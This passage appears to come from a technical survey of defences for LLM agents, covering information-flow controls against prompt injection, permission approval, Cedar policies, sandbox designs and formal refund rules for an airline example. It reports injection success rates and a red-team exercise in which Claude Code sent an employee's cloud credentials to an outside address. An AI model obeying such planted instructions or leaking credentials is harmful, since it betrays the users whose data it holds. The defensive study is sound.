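These policies would stop most useful work if every untrusted email entered the conversation, because everything the model proposed afterwards would also count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. To summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the main model calls a second, isolated model that has no tools to write the summary, then passes the result to the messaging tool without reading it. When the main model needs information from the emails, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker controls at most one bit.

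With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With those policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, the other components FIDES adds lowered task success by 6.3%.

CaMeL separates the work more strictly, using two models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program with every step the task needs. The other has no tools and processes untrusted data when the program calls for it. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can influence which branch runs, but it cannot add a step.

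Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent hands subtasks to others, and tested five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of this improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to a model may do better than a benchmark's fixed attacks.

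In every attack that still succeeded, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as a trusted request. No attack succeeded once Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately.

With this security, agents complete fewer tasks and take longer. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Flowsh* (2026) applies tracking to the command line that an agent uses, and in the stricter of two settings, tasks took 25% to 34% longer.

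Neither system would catch the airline customer's lie. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, so the false date would carry a trusted label. The airline could label customers' messages as untrusted, but then even an honest customer's request could not lead to a cancellation. The labels record who supplied a statement, but not whether it is true.

### How well people check permissions

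Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked before every file change, command or network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, but it does mean that any dangerous request arrived among many ordinary ones.

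One remedy is to ask the user less often. Running commands in a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Anthropic also built an automatic mode that approves safer actions without asking, and it catches about 83% of the cases in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Tracking data can also reduce the number of requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES needed roughly 40% fewer human approvals than an agent that tracked labels but did not hide untrusted data.

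In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal argue that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They consider human review right for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

Reviewing a whole policy before it takes effect avoids the constant interruptions, but people find policies hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, they saw two AWS policies that looked different but allowed the same access, and were asked what had changed. Only 16 of the 41 (39%) recognized that nobody had lost access when they read the policies themselves, compared with 38 (93%) when they had a tool called PolicySummarizer.

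PolicySummarizer first computes an exact expression for the resources a policy allows. This expression can be thousands of characters long, so an LLM shortens it, and the tool measures how closely the short version matches the original. If the match is too poor, the user sees the exact version instead.

Everyone in the study read the raw policies first and used the tool second, so some of the improvement may come from having already seen the task. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the score to about 70% at most. They also acknowledge a program that only tests whether two policies are equivalent could have solved this task. Their tool is more useful when the policies differ, because it describes how they differ.

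Having an LLM do the review instead works poorly. In the same study, the reasoning models tested correctly predicted 59% to 68% of a policy's decisions. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the policy should have allowed half the requests. Newer models may do better.

### Writing policies with models

Models are much better at writing valid policies than correct ones. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 written requirements and asked for Cedar policies. Over 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's and 31% of Claude Opus 5's met every requirement.

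A typical mistake is to write an exception to one rule in a way that also overrides another. For example, a company lets its finance managers make payments only in office hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company network. If a model writes the network exception as a separate permit rule, managers on the network can also make payments at midnight. Similarly, if the airline added a permit rule for business-class bookings without repeating the ownership condition, any customer could cancel any business-class booking. A forbid rule for everyone who is neither the owner nor a supervisor would prevent this, since no later permit rule could override it.

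*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one before a model writes the policy. From these conditions, the system calculates floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which set the most it may allow. For the airline, a floor could require that customers with unlocked accounts can cancel their own bookings, and a ceiling could limit cancellation to those customers and supervisors. Once the model has written the policy, a solver tests it against every floor and ceiling. When a test fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example of a request that the policy decides wrongly.

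AutoCedar's policies matched the correct policy exactly in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policies directly. On requests based on real requirements documents, AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of 270 correctly, compared with 109 of 253 for the directly written policies. The totals differ because each method also produced its own vocabulary of users, resources and actions, and these vocabularies could not express every request. Most of the errors in the directly written policies came from one set of medical-records requirements.

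AutoCedar failed to finish three of the 200 cases, and the other 19 errors all came from the approved floors and ceilings. In 16 of those 19, a floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied, and the solver enforced the mistake. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so the number of such mistakes a person would catch is unknown.

### When a permission rule becomes a domain rule

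An attribute rule can include the airline's 24-hour limit. This version of the customer rule uses times in seconds, and 24 hours is 86,400 seconds:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource is Reservation
)
when {
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.now - resource.createdAt <= 86400
};
```

The booking in the airline case is 259,200 seconds (three days) old, so Cedar now denies the cancellation. Buliani and colleagues recommend similar rules, such as capping refunds and restricting appointment bookings to business hours. In this example, the same comparison serves as both the permission check and the consistency check.

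The time comparison works only if the gateway reads the creation time from the booking database. If the model supplies the time as an argument, it can pass along a false time from the customer, and Cedar will then allow the call.

The airline could add its other conditions in the same way. Cabin class and flight status are fields in the records. Insurance is harder to check, because coverage depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which may exist only in the conversation.

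Whether to put all of this in the permission policy depends partly on who owns the rules. A security team decides that customers cannot access each other's bookings, and this rule rarely changes. The fares department sets the 24-hour limit and may extend it during a week of storms. If both rules are in one file, either changes to the limit have to wait for a security review, or the fares staff can also edit the security rule.

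The rules also depend on different facts. Ownership and roles come from the login and account systems. Cancellation rules need the booking, the flight and the insurance terms, and the gateway has to fetch current values for each call. A stored copy may still list a flight as scheduled five minutes after the airline cancelled it, and the engine would then refuse a customer who is entitled to a refund.

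The biggest difference appears when a rule concerns a sequence of events, because Cedar decides one request at a time. Suppose the customer in the airline case pays to upgrade the three-day-old booking to business class and asks to cancel it a minute later. The upgrade is allowed, and the cancellation now meets the business-class condition, so a policy that checks each request separately approves both. To prevent this, the airline needs a rule that takes the earlier upgrade into account.

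Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could be extended to check the whole sequence of actions, so a permission system can do this in principle. The airline could also record the original cabin class and pass it to Cedar as another attribute. But someone has to notice that upgrades affect cancellations and keep the recorded class correct through every change to the booking.

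## Sandboxing the process that runs the model's code

A permission check decides whether a call may go ahead but does not control what a program does once it is running. This matters most when the model wrote the program. Suppose the airline's assistant can run short Python scripts, for example to read a spreadsheet of bookings that a travel agent uploads. Nobody reviews the scripts before they run, and hidden instructions in the spreadsheet could influence what the model writes. A sandbox restricts what a script can reach, whatever the script contains.

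A running program, or process, can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some sandboxes make the computer's own kernel refuse certain system calls, and others give the process a different kernel to handle its calls.

### Limits on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes use the kernel of the host, the computer they run on. On macOS, a built-in mechanism, Seatbelt, enforces a written policy on what a process may do. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a process with a restricted view of the files and network, and seccomp limits which system calls the process can make. The sandboxed process still shares the kernel with every other program on the host, so a kernel bug could expose them all.

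Tight limits on system calls can break legitimate programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) note in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needs 224. An engineer who knows a program well can allow only the calls it uses, but nobody knows in advance which calls a model's next script will use, so the list of allowed calls has to be broad.

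These sandboxes add very little delay. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured their own sandbox, which combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux mechanism for restricting access to files and network ports. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a database inside it ran at normal speed. Starting the same command in Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long. They give bubblewrap's start-up time as about 30 milliseconds. BoxLite, which makes sandbox software, measured how long it takes to prepare a Seatbelt policy on a Mac and got 5 to 10 milliseconds.

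The sandbox in Claude Code is fairly easy to set up. According to Anthropic's documentation, it works on macOS without any installation. Linux users install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile. A few tools, including Docker, do not work inside the sandbox.

If this sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code stop instead.

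### Containers with a kernel of their own

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs. An ordinary container uses the host's kernel, with limits similar to those above. gVisor adds a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host.

When a script in a gVisor container tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry has no direct access to the host's files, so it has another process, the Gofer, open the file. The script has no direct contact with the host's kernel. As gVisor's introduction explains, the Sentry makes some system calls to the host for its own needs, but the script cannot directly control them.

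Calculations in gVisor run at full speed because the processor executes the script's instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes the overhead mainly to system calls, file access and network traffic. Engineers at Ant, a Chinese payments company, reported in a post for gVisor (2021) that intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary system call. But most programs spend little of their time on system calls. After some tuning, gVisor's overhead was less than 1% for 70% of Ant's applications and less than 3% for another 25%.

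The delay is also small compared with the time a model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents in a healthcare company that run under gVisor. It reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

Programs that mostly pass data back and forth slow down more. In a web-server test in *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025), gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing system.

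gVisor does not support every Linux system call, so some programs fail or behave differently. Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, took this seriously enough to make more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that the company also made fixes for problems its real workloads revealed.

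### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own virtual hardware and runs a complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A script can use every feature of the guest kernel, because the design treats that kernel as untrusted. The processor and the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, limit what the guest can reach.

The guest still shares the hardware, the monitor and the host kernel's support for virtualization. That leaves less code to attack than a whole kernel, especially if the monitor is small. Firecracker, which AWS built to run many customers' programs on the same machines, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older monitor. Both also rely on about 120,000 lines of virtualization code in the Linux kernel.

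Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts a minimal virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and uses about 3 MB of extra memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Disk and network access were much slower than on the bare machine, with about 13,000 small disk reads per second instead of 340,000 and about 15 gigabits of network data per second instead of 44. These figures are from 2020, and the developers expected to improve them.

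Moore and Zenla measured a much longer start-up time of 2.4 seconds for Firecracker. They timed everything up to a running container, while AWS timed only the boot of a stripped-down system. Using Ubuntu's standard kernel in the guest added 0.9 seconds in AWS's tests. On Moore and Zenla's machine, Docker started in 0.57 seconds, gVisor in 0.68 and Kata Containers, another system based on virtual machines, in 1.9.

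The start-up times in the table come from different machines and give only a rough comparison.

| Design | Shared with the host | Start-up | Main slowdown | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | The whole kernel | About 5 to 30 ms | Very little | Little to install; some tools fail |
| Container with gVisor | The host kernel, which the program cannot call directly | About 0.7 s | System calls, files and network | Works with existing containers; some system calls are missing |
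| Virtual machine | Hardware, the monitor and the kernel's virtualization support | Under 0.125 s for a minimal boot, 1.9 to 2.4 s for a full container | Disk and network | Runs most Linux software; needs a guest kernel and usually hardware support |

### Where the time goes in practice

Agents often wait longer for software to load than for isolation to be set up. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages not already stored on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. When they instead restored a snapshot, a saved copy of a process with a package already in memory, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

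*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 144 programming tasks. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, not counting downloads. The containers averaged 3.5 GB, and preparing their files caused most of the delay. The airline could therefore save more time by keeping snapshots or a few sandboxes ready than by choosing weaker isolation.

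Memory limits also need to allow for short peaks. One of the tasks used 264 MB on average but briefly needed 4,060 MB. A limit close to the average would have killed the process and lost the agent's work so far.

Inconvenience can stop people from using a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Common complaints were about installation, sharing files with the sandbox, and setting up familiar tools again inside it. The survey was informal and drew on the author's own contacts, so the percentage is only rough.

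### Choosing what the process can reach

With any design, someone has to decide which files the process can see, which it can change, which addresses it can contact and where its credentials are. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits on all of these and on environment variables, which are settings a process inherits from the program that started it and sometimes contain passwords.

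Claude Code's sandbox allows commands to read almost the whole computer by default. This is convenient, because programming tools keep their files in many places, but it can leave saved passwords and private documents readable. A developer can hide the home folder and make only the current project visible again:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
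      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The airline's scripts need even less, just Python, a few packages and the uploaded spreadsheet. The airline can start with a sandbox where no files are visible and then add those.

Write access should be narrower than read access. Claude Code's commands can change files only in the current project folder and its subfolders unless the user adds others. The airline's scripts need only an empty temporary folder. Claude Cowork has a setting for shared folders that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. Sandlock can hold all changes in a separate place until the user reviews them and decides whether to keep them.

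The safest network policy starts with no access and adds addresses as needed. Claude Code's commands reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against a list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent can send out any secret it can read if the network is open, and it can tamper with the system to regain network access if file access is unrestricted.

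A list of allowed addresses is still a coarse control, because data can leave through any of them. Sandlock's rules can also specify which kind of web request a process may make and to which page. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can read those details only if the process accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic.

The right network setting may also change during a task. Installing a package requires internet access, but testing it usually does not, so Sandlock can withdraw access between the two steps. It can also split a job into separate processes, one that reads private files without network access and another that uses the network but cannot read those files. Sandlock does not inspect the data that the first process passes to the second.

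Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, where a script running inside it cannot read them. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent has a limited credential for saving code to a GitHub repository. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that credential and the destination, then attaches the real one. *Tracekit Box* (2026) does this more generally. Its virtual machine contains only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host inserts the real password in requests to specified addresses. If a response contains the password, the proxy removes it.

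In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Sandbox settings that hid the credentials file or blocked the address would have prevented the leak.

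### Three designs at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it uses all three kinds of isolation in different products. It chooses each product's sandbox based on where the code runs and how well the user can supervise it.

**Claude.ai**, the chat service, runs the model's code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, mainly to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers' data separate. Each container is temporary and has no access to files on the user's computer. Users don't have to judge any commands, but the agent cannot work directly in their folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

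Claude Code has to work on the developer's own computer, with the developer's files and tools. To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic added a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without approval, and Claude Code asks the user mainly when a command needs access beyond those limits.

Anthropic measured the 84% fall in permission prompts among its own staff, and the figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

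The design still depends partly on the user's judgement. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose running it outside, and a user can approve this without thinking. A developer who can read shell commands at least has a chance of noticing a dangerous one. Companies can turn off the option to run commands outside the sandbox.

**Claude Cowork** is for office workers, who usually cannot judge whether a command is safe to run. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access only to the folders the user selects. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it had the authority to run a command without the sandbox.

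In that version, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and the agent could not even help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved out local connectors, which are programs that link the agent to other software on the computer. Because these connectors now run outside the virtual machine, users or administrators have to decide which ones to trust, as with any other program they install.

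Cowork's virtual machine also limits what companies can monitor. Many companies run security software that checks each computer for suspicious activity, but this software registers the virtual machine as a single process and cannot monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export activity logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but does not replace live monitoring. A company may reasonably prefer a lighter sandbox if its security team needs to see what the agent is doing in real time.

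### Allowed requests in the airline case

Isolation can fail because kernels, monitors and proxies can contain bugs or be misconfigured. But the airline case goes wrong even when isolation works, because the booking system is outside the sandbox, at an address the cancellation tool has to reach. A request to cancel the 72-hour-old booking is a valid message to that address, just like a request to cancel a booking made an hour ago.

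Moving the tool into a virtual machine would not help, because the virtual machine would need the same connection. A proxy that can read the request offers more control. It could allow booking lookups but block every cancellation, which would suit an assistant that only answers questions. An assistant that may cancel some bookings needs a check of the creation time and the other three conditions. The airline could program the proxy to look these up, but that would mean building a consistency check into the proxy.

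The cancellation may not even run in the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while its built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permissions. If the airline similarly sandboxes only the model's Python scripts, cancel_reservation runs outside the sandbox, in the airline's ordinary application. The airline therefore needs to record which tools run inside the sandbox.

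Sandlock can discard changes to files, but deleting the sandbox does not take back a message already sent over the network.

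## Writing down the domain as rules a program can check

To reject the cancellation of the 72-hour-old booking, a program needs the airline's rules in a form it can evaluate. A domain model provides this. It is an explicit, machine-readable account of one field of activity, and it has five parts:

- kinds of things, such as customers, bookings and flights;
- relations between them, such as a customer owning a booking;
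- recorded facts about particular things, such as a booking's creation time;
- invariants, which are statements that must always hold, for example that a booking keeps the same number of passengers;
- actions, each with a precondition that must hold beforehand and an effect, which is the change the action makes.

Most of the recorded facts are already in the company's database. *The Agent Knew* (2026) prints a record from the airline benchmark that closely resembles the one in the airline case. The ticket is in economy, the insurance field contains "no", and the creation time is 09:36 on 12 May, three days before the benchmark's current date. The simulated customer demands a full refund as a silver member. Membership is not a condition for cancelling, so a program that applies the policy's conditions ignores it, even if the customer mentions it repeatedly.

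Some rules also depend on what the agent has already done. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that lets the agent cancel a booking only after an earlier call has confirmed that the customer has not flown any part of it. A program can check this rule only if it keeps a log of calls and their results.

### Refund eligibility as a formula

In the airline case, the refund follows from the cancellation, so the formula has to decide whether the airline may cancel booking b. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the policy becomes:

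eligible(b) = ¬flown(b) ∧ (age(b) ≤ 24 hours ∨ airline_cancelled(b) ∨ business(b) ∨ (insured(b) ∧ covered(b)))

Here flown(b) means that the customer has flown some part of the trip, and covered(b) means that the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. With the facts of the case, the formula gives:

eligible(b) = ¬false ∧ (72 ≤ 24 ∨ false ∨ false ∨ (false ∧ covered(b)))

= true ∧ (false ∨ false ∨ false ∨ false)

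= false

The program does not need a value for covered(b), because "false and anything" is false. It would need one if the customer were insured. The airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* take the reason from what the customer writes, while the retail rules rely on the state of each order. An insured customer could lie about the reason, as this one lied about the date, and the booking record would not reveal the lie.

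Whoever writes the formula also has to resolve ambiguities in the written policy, and should record each choice where the fares department can review it. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 15 ambiguities in this airline policy. For example, "within the last 24 hrs" may or may not include exactly 24 hours. A "business flight" could be one originally booked in business class or one upgraded later. The four conditions could apply to the cancellation itself or only to the refund, in which case a customer who doesn't qualify for a refund could still cancel. GPT-5 read the policy both ways in different runs of the same task.

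### Three ways to write the rules

The simplest way is an ordinary function:

```
def eligible(b, now):
    return not b.flown and (
        now - b.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
        or b.airline_cancelled
        or b.cabin == "business"
        or (b.insured and b.reason_covered)
    )
```

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes one Python function for each tool that changes the database. Each function reads the proposed arguments and all earlier tool results, then returns any violations that the records prove. Any programmer can read and test these functions.

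*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) allows less freedom. Its rules can only combine tools with conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", from a fixed list of tested functions. This limits what a rule can express but makes badly formed rules easier to detect.

A function checks one booking at a time. To find out whether any booking of a certain kind could qualify, engineers can write the rules as **logical formulas for a solver**. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for such values, and its formulas can include numbers as well as true-or-false statements. The "theories" are the rules of arithmetic and the rules for other kinds of data.

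Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a customer can ever cancel an economy booking more than 24 hours old when the airline has not cancelled the flight. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the question is:

```
(declare-const age Real)   ; hours since booking
(declare-const flown Bool)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const business Bool)
(declare-const insured Bool)
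(declare-const covered Bool)

; the booking is eligible
(assert (and (not flown)
             (or (<= age 24.0) airline_cancelled business
                 (and insured covered))))

; the kind of booking in question
(assert (> age 24.0))
(assert (not airline_cancelled))
(assert (not business))
(check-sat)
```

The result is "sat", and the engineer can request an example, such as an insured booking 25 hours old with a covered reason. After the engineer adds `(assert (not insured))`, the result is "unsat", meaning no uninsured booking meets the conditions. This one query covers every age above 24 hours, which no set of test bookings could do.

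A solver can also examine sequences of actions. *MANTRA* (2026) encodes an action's precondition as a constraint on one step and its effect as a constraint on the next. The airline could use such a model to check whether two permitted actions can lead to the cancellation of an uninsured, three-day-old economy booking. The solver would find that a customer can upgrade to business class and then cancel, which checking each request separately would miss. Customers cannot get the same result by adding insurance, because the policy of Barres and colleagues does not allow that after booking.

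Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, apply a solver to a whole set of rules. Their system, VERIMED, translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into SMT formulas. It then tested whether the requirements contradict each other, whether each one can be triggered, whether it can be violated, and whether the others already imply it.

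VERIMED found no contradictions but flagged two requirements as redundant. One called for an alarm if the pressure in a vein line falls below a limit. Another stated that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, which would make the alarm pointless. But that requirement describes how the machine should behave, and a fault could still cause the machine to violate it, so deleting the alarm would be a mistake. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements.

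The third option is an **ontology**, a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Its T-Box defines classes and relations, and its A-Box contains facts about particular things. For example, the airline's T-Box could define "business flex" as a type of business ticket. A rule about business tickets would then apply to business flex automatically, whereas the Python function above would reject a ticket whose cabin field contains "business flex".

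Ontologies are useful when several departments or companies need to share terms, but they suit some rules poorly. OWL, the standard ontology language, cannot subtract one time from another, so the 24-hour test would still need code or a separate rule language. For a policy as small as the airline's cancellation rules, it is probably enough to have a function at run time and an SMT version to examine the rules beforehand. The airline should test the two against each other, since someone may change one and forget the other.

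### Compiling an ontology into tools

An ontology restricts an agent only if a program enforces it. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn the ontology's T-Box into tools, and the agent can create or change records only through those tools.

They distinguish hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints come from the formal definitions in the ontology, such as which classes a relation may connect and what type of value a field accepts, and the tools check them on every call. When the agent records a temperature, for example, the tool checks the number and the unit before saving anything. If the check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can correct the call or look for the missing information. Soft constraints, such as naming conventions, come from comments in the ontology,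 and the agent receives them as instructions.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 30 chemistry papers about metal-organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. The agent had to extract the steps, chemicals and products of each synthesis. Its precision was 84% and its recall 81%. Every chemical entry it produced was correct, but it found only 58% of the chemicals in the papers. When the researchers turned off the error messages and the checks behind them, the agent recorded fewer complete synthesis steps.

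The checks cover only a record's form, so a temperature of 80°C passes even if the paper gives 60°C. An airline tool compiled only from class definitions would likewise accept a false creation time if it was a valid date.

### When a fact is missing

Under a closed-world reading, a program assumes that any statement not on record is false, while under an open-world reading it treats that statement as unknown. Most databases use the closed-world reading and OWL uses the open-world one, so the same rule can give different results in a database and in OWL.

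The table applies the eligibility formula to bookings with one missing fact. In all three, the airline has not cancelled the flight.

| Known facts | Missing fact | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, 72 hours old, not flown, reason that insurance would cover | Insurance | Reject | Undecided |
| Economy, 1 hour old, not flown | Insurance | Allow | Allow |
| Business class, three weeks old | Whether the customer has flown | Allow | Undecided |

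Treating missing facts as false is not always the cautious choice. Under this closed-world reading, the program may wrongly refuse an insured customer in the first row. In the third row, it may refund a partly used ticket, because the formula contains "not flown" and the program takes the missing entry to mean that no flight has taken place.

The wording of a rule has the same effect. In NOMOS, a precondition blocks a call until a fact holds, while a prohibition blocks a call only while a fact holds. If the fact is missing, the precondition blocks the call and the prohibition lets it through. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization. The airline could likewise require a record that the trip is unflown before allowing cancellation, instead of prohibiting cancellation if a record shows a flown segment.

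Another approach is to choose a default for each fact. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, write policies in answer set programming, a form of logic where a conclusion can hold by default until an exception is known. The airline could assume that a customer has no insurance if that field is empty, and that they have flown if the flight status is missing. It may still wrongly refuse customers, so it would be better to look up the missing field first.

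Under the open-world reading, a rule that every booking must have an owner does not catch a booking with no owner listed, because an OWL reasoner infers that the owner exists but is not on record. Zhou and colleagues' tools avoid this problem by returning an error when a required field is empty.

### Errors in translating the policy

Translating the written policy into rules is the weak step, because no one can prove that a formula means the same as an English sentence. Models make the translation much faster, but the rules they write need checking.

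Yu and colleagues used a 26-billion-parameter model to extract rules from the benchmark's policies. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 (37%) had structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work as written. In the simpler retail domain, 7 of 53 (13%) had such defects. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. A larger model made fewer such errors, but one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

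A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools, but it cannot find a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing. In a telecom policy, for example, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed the task correctly.

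Human review helps but also misses errors. He et al. had a model draft 24 formulas for the airline policy, then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours. When they later examined their results, they still found rules to correct and add.

Unit tests are another way to check the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that 16 airline rules, which a model generated in a single call, gave the expected result in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. However, such tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

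Experiments by Nair and colleagues show how the translation of a policy into rules can limit the accuracy of every later answer. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once. Four other models then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver applied the rules to those facts. On airline baggage fees, the three larger models reached 94% to 100% accuracy, compared with at most 38% when they worked from the policy in the prompt. On income tax, all four models scored 31%. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of the translated policies, and identical scores from such different models suggest that the shared tax rules were the problem. On a workplace-conduct policy, where the hard part was judging the situation, using the solver did not consistently improve results.

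### Rules to enforce and rules to rely on

A translation can be useful without being exact, but which errors are acceptable depends on how a program uses it. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, distinguish two uses. A rule that a program enforces must be sufficient for the intent, meaning it allows only what the policy's author would allow. A rule that a program relies on without checking must be necessary for the intent, meaning it assumes only what the policy guarantees.

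For example, if nobody knows whether the 24-hour limit includes exactly 24 hours, a gate can safely enforce "less than 24 hours", because both readings allow that. An accounting program that relies on the gate should assume only "at most 24 hours" for cancellations under this condition. If it assumed "less than 24 hours", it could fail on a legitimate cancellation at exactly 24 hours.

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model proposes four formulas for it:

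- TLS_JWT requires mutual TLS, in which the two computers show each other certificates, and also a signed token (a JWT) that authorizes payments.
- TLS_IP requires mutual TLS and an approved network address.
- TLS requires only mutual TLS.
- CRED requires any valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate.

A solver orders the formulas by strength. TLS_JWT and TLS_IP each imply TLS, which implies CRED. The system then gives a model the original sentence and its context, and the model judges one step between neighbouring formulas at a time.

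To find a rule to enforce, the system starts with the strongest formulas and tries to weaken them. Weakening TLS_JWT to TLS would also allow configurations that satisfy TLS ∧ ¬JWT, where every request uses mutual TLS but some have no payment token. The system uses the model to judge whether those extra configurations satisfy the sentence. To find a rule to rely on, the system starts with the weakest formula and uses the model to judge whether the sentence guarantees what each stronger formula adds.

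In the first context, the service handles card payments on an open network and must meet an industry standard that requires proof of authorization. TLS_IP fails because no list of addresses could cover all legitimate customers. Weakening TLS_JWT would lose the proof of authorization. The search from below also ends at TLS_JWT, so the sentence has one meaning in this context.

In the second context, the company requires two independent layers of protection. Either TLS_JWT or TLS_IP is now sufficient, but the strongest formula that the model accepts as necessary is TLS. The system describes the gap between the two results as another formula:

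TLS ∧ ¬JWT ∧ ¬IP

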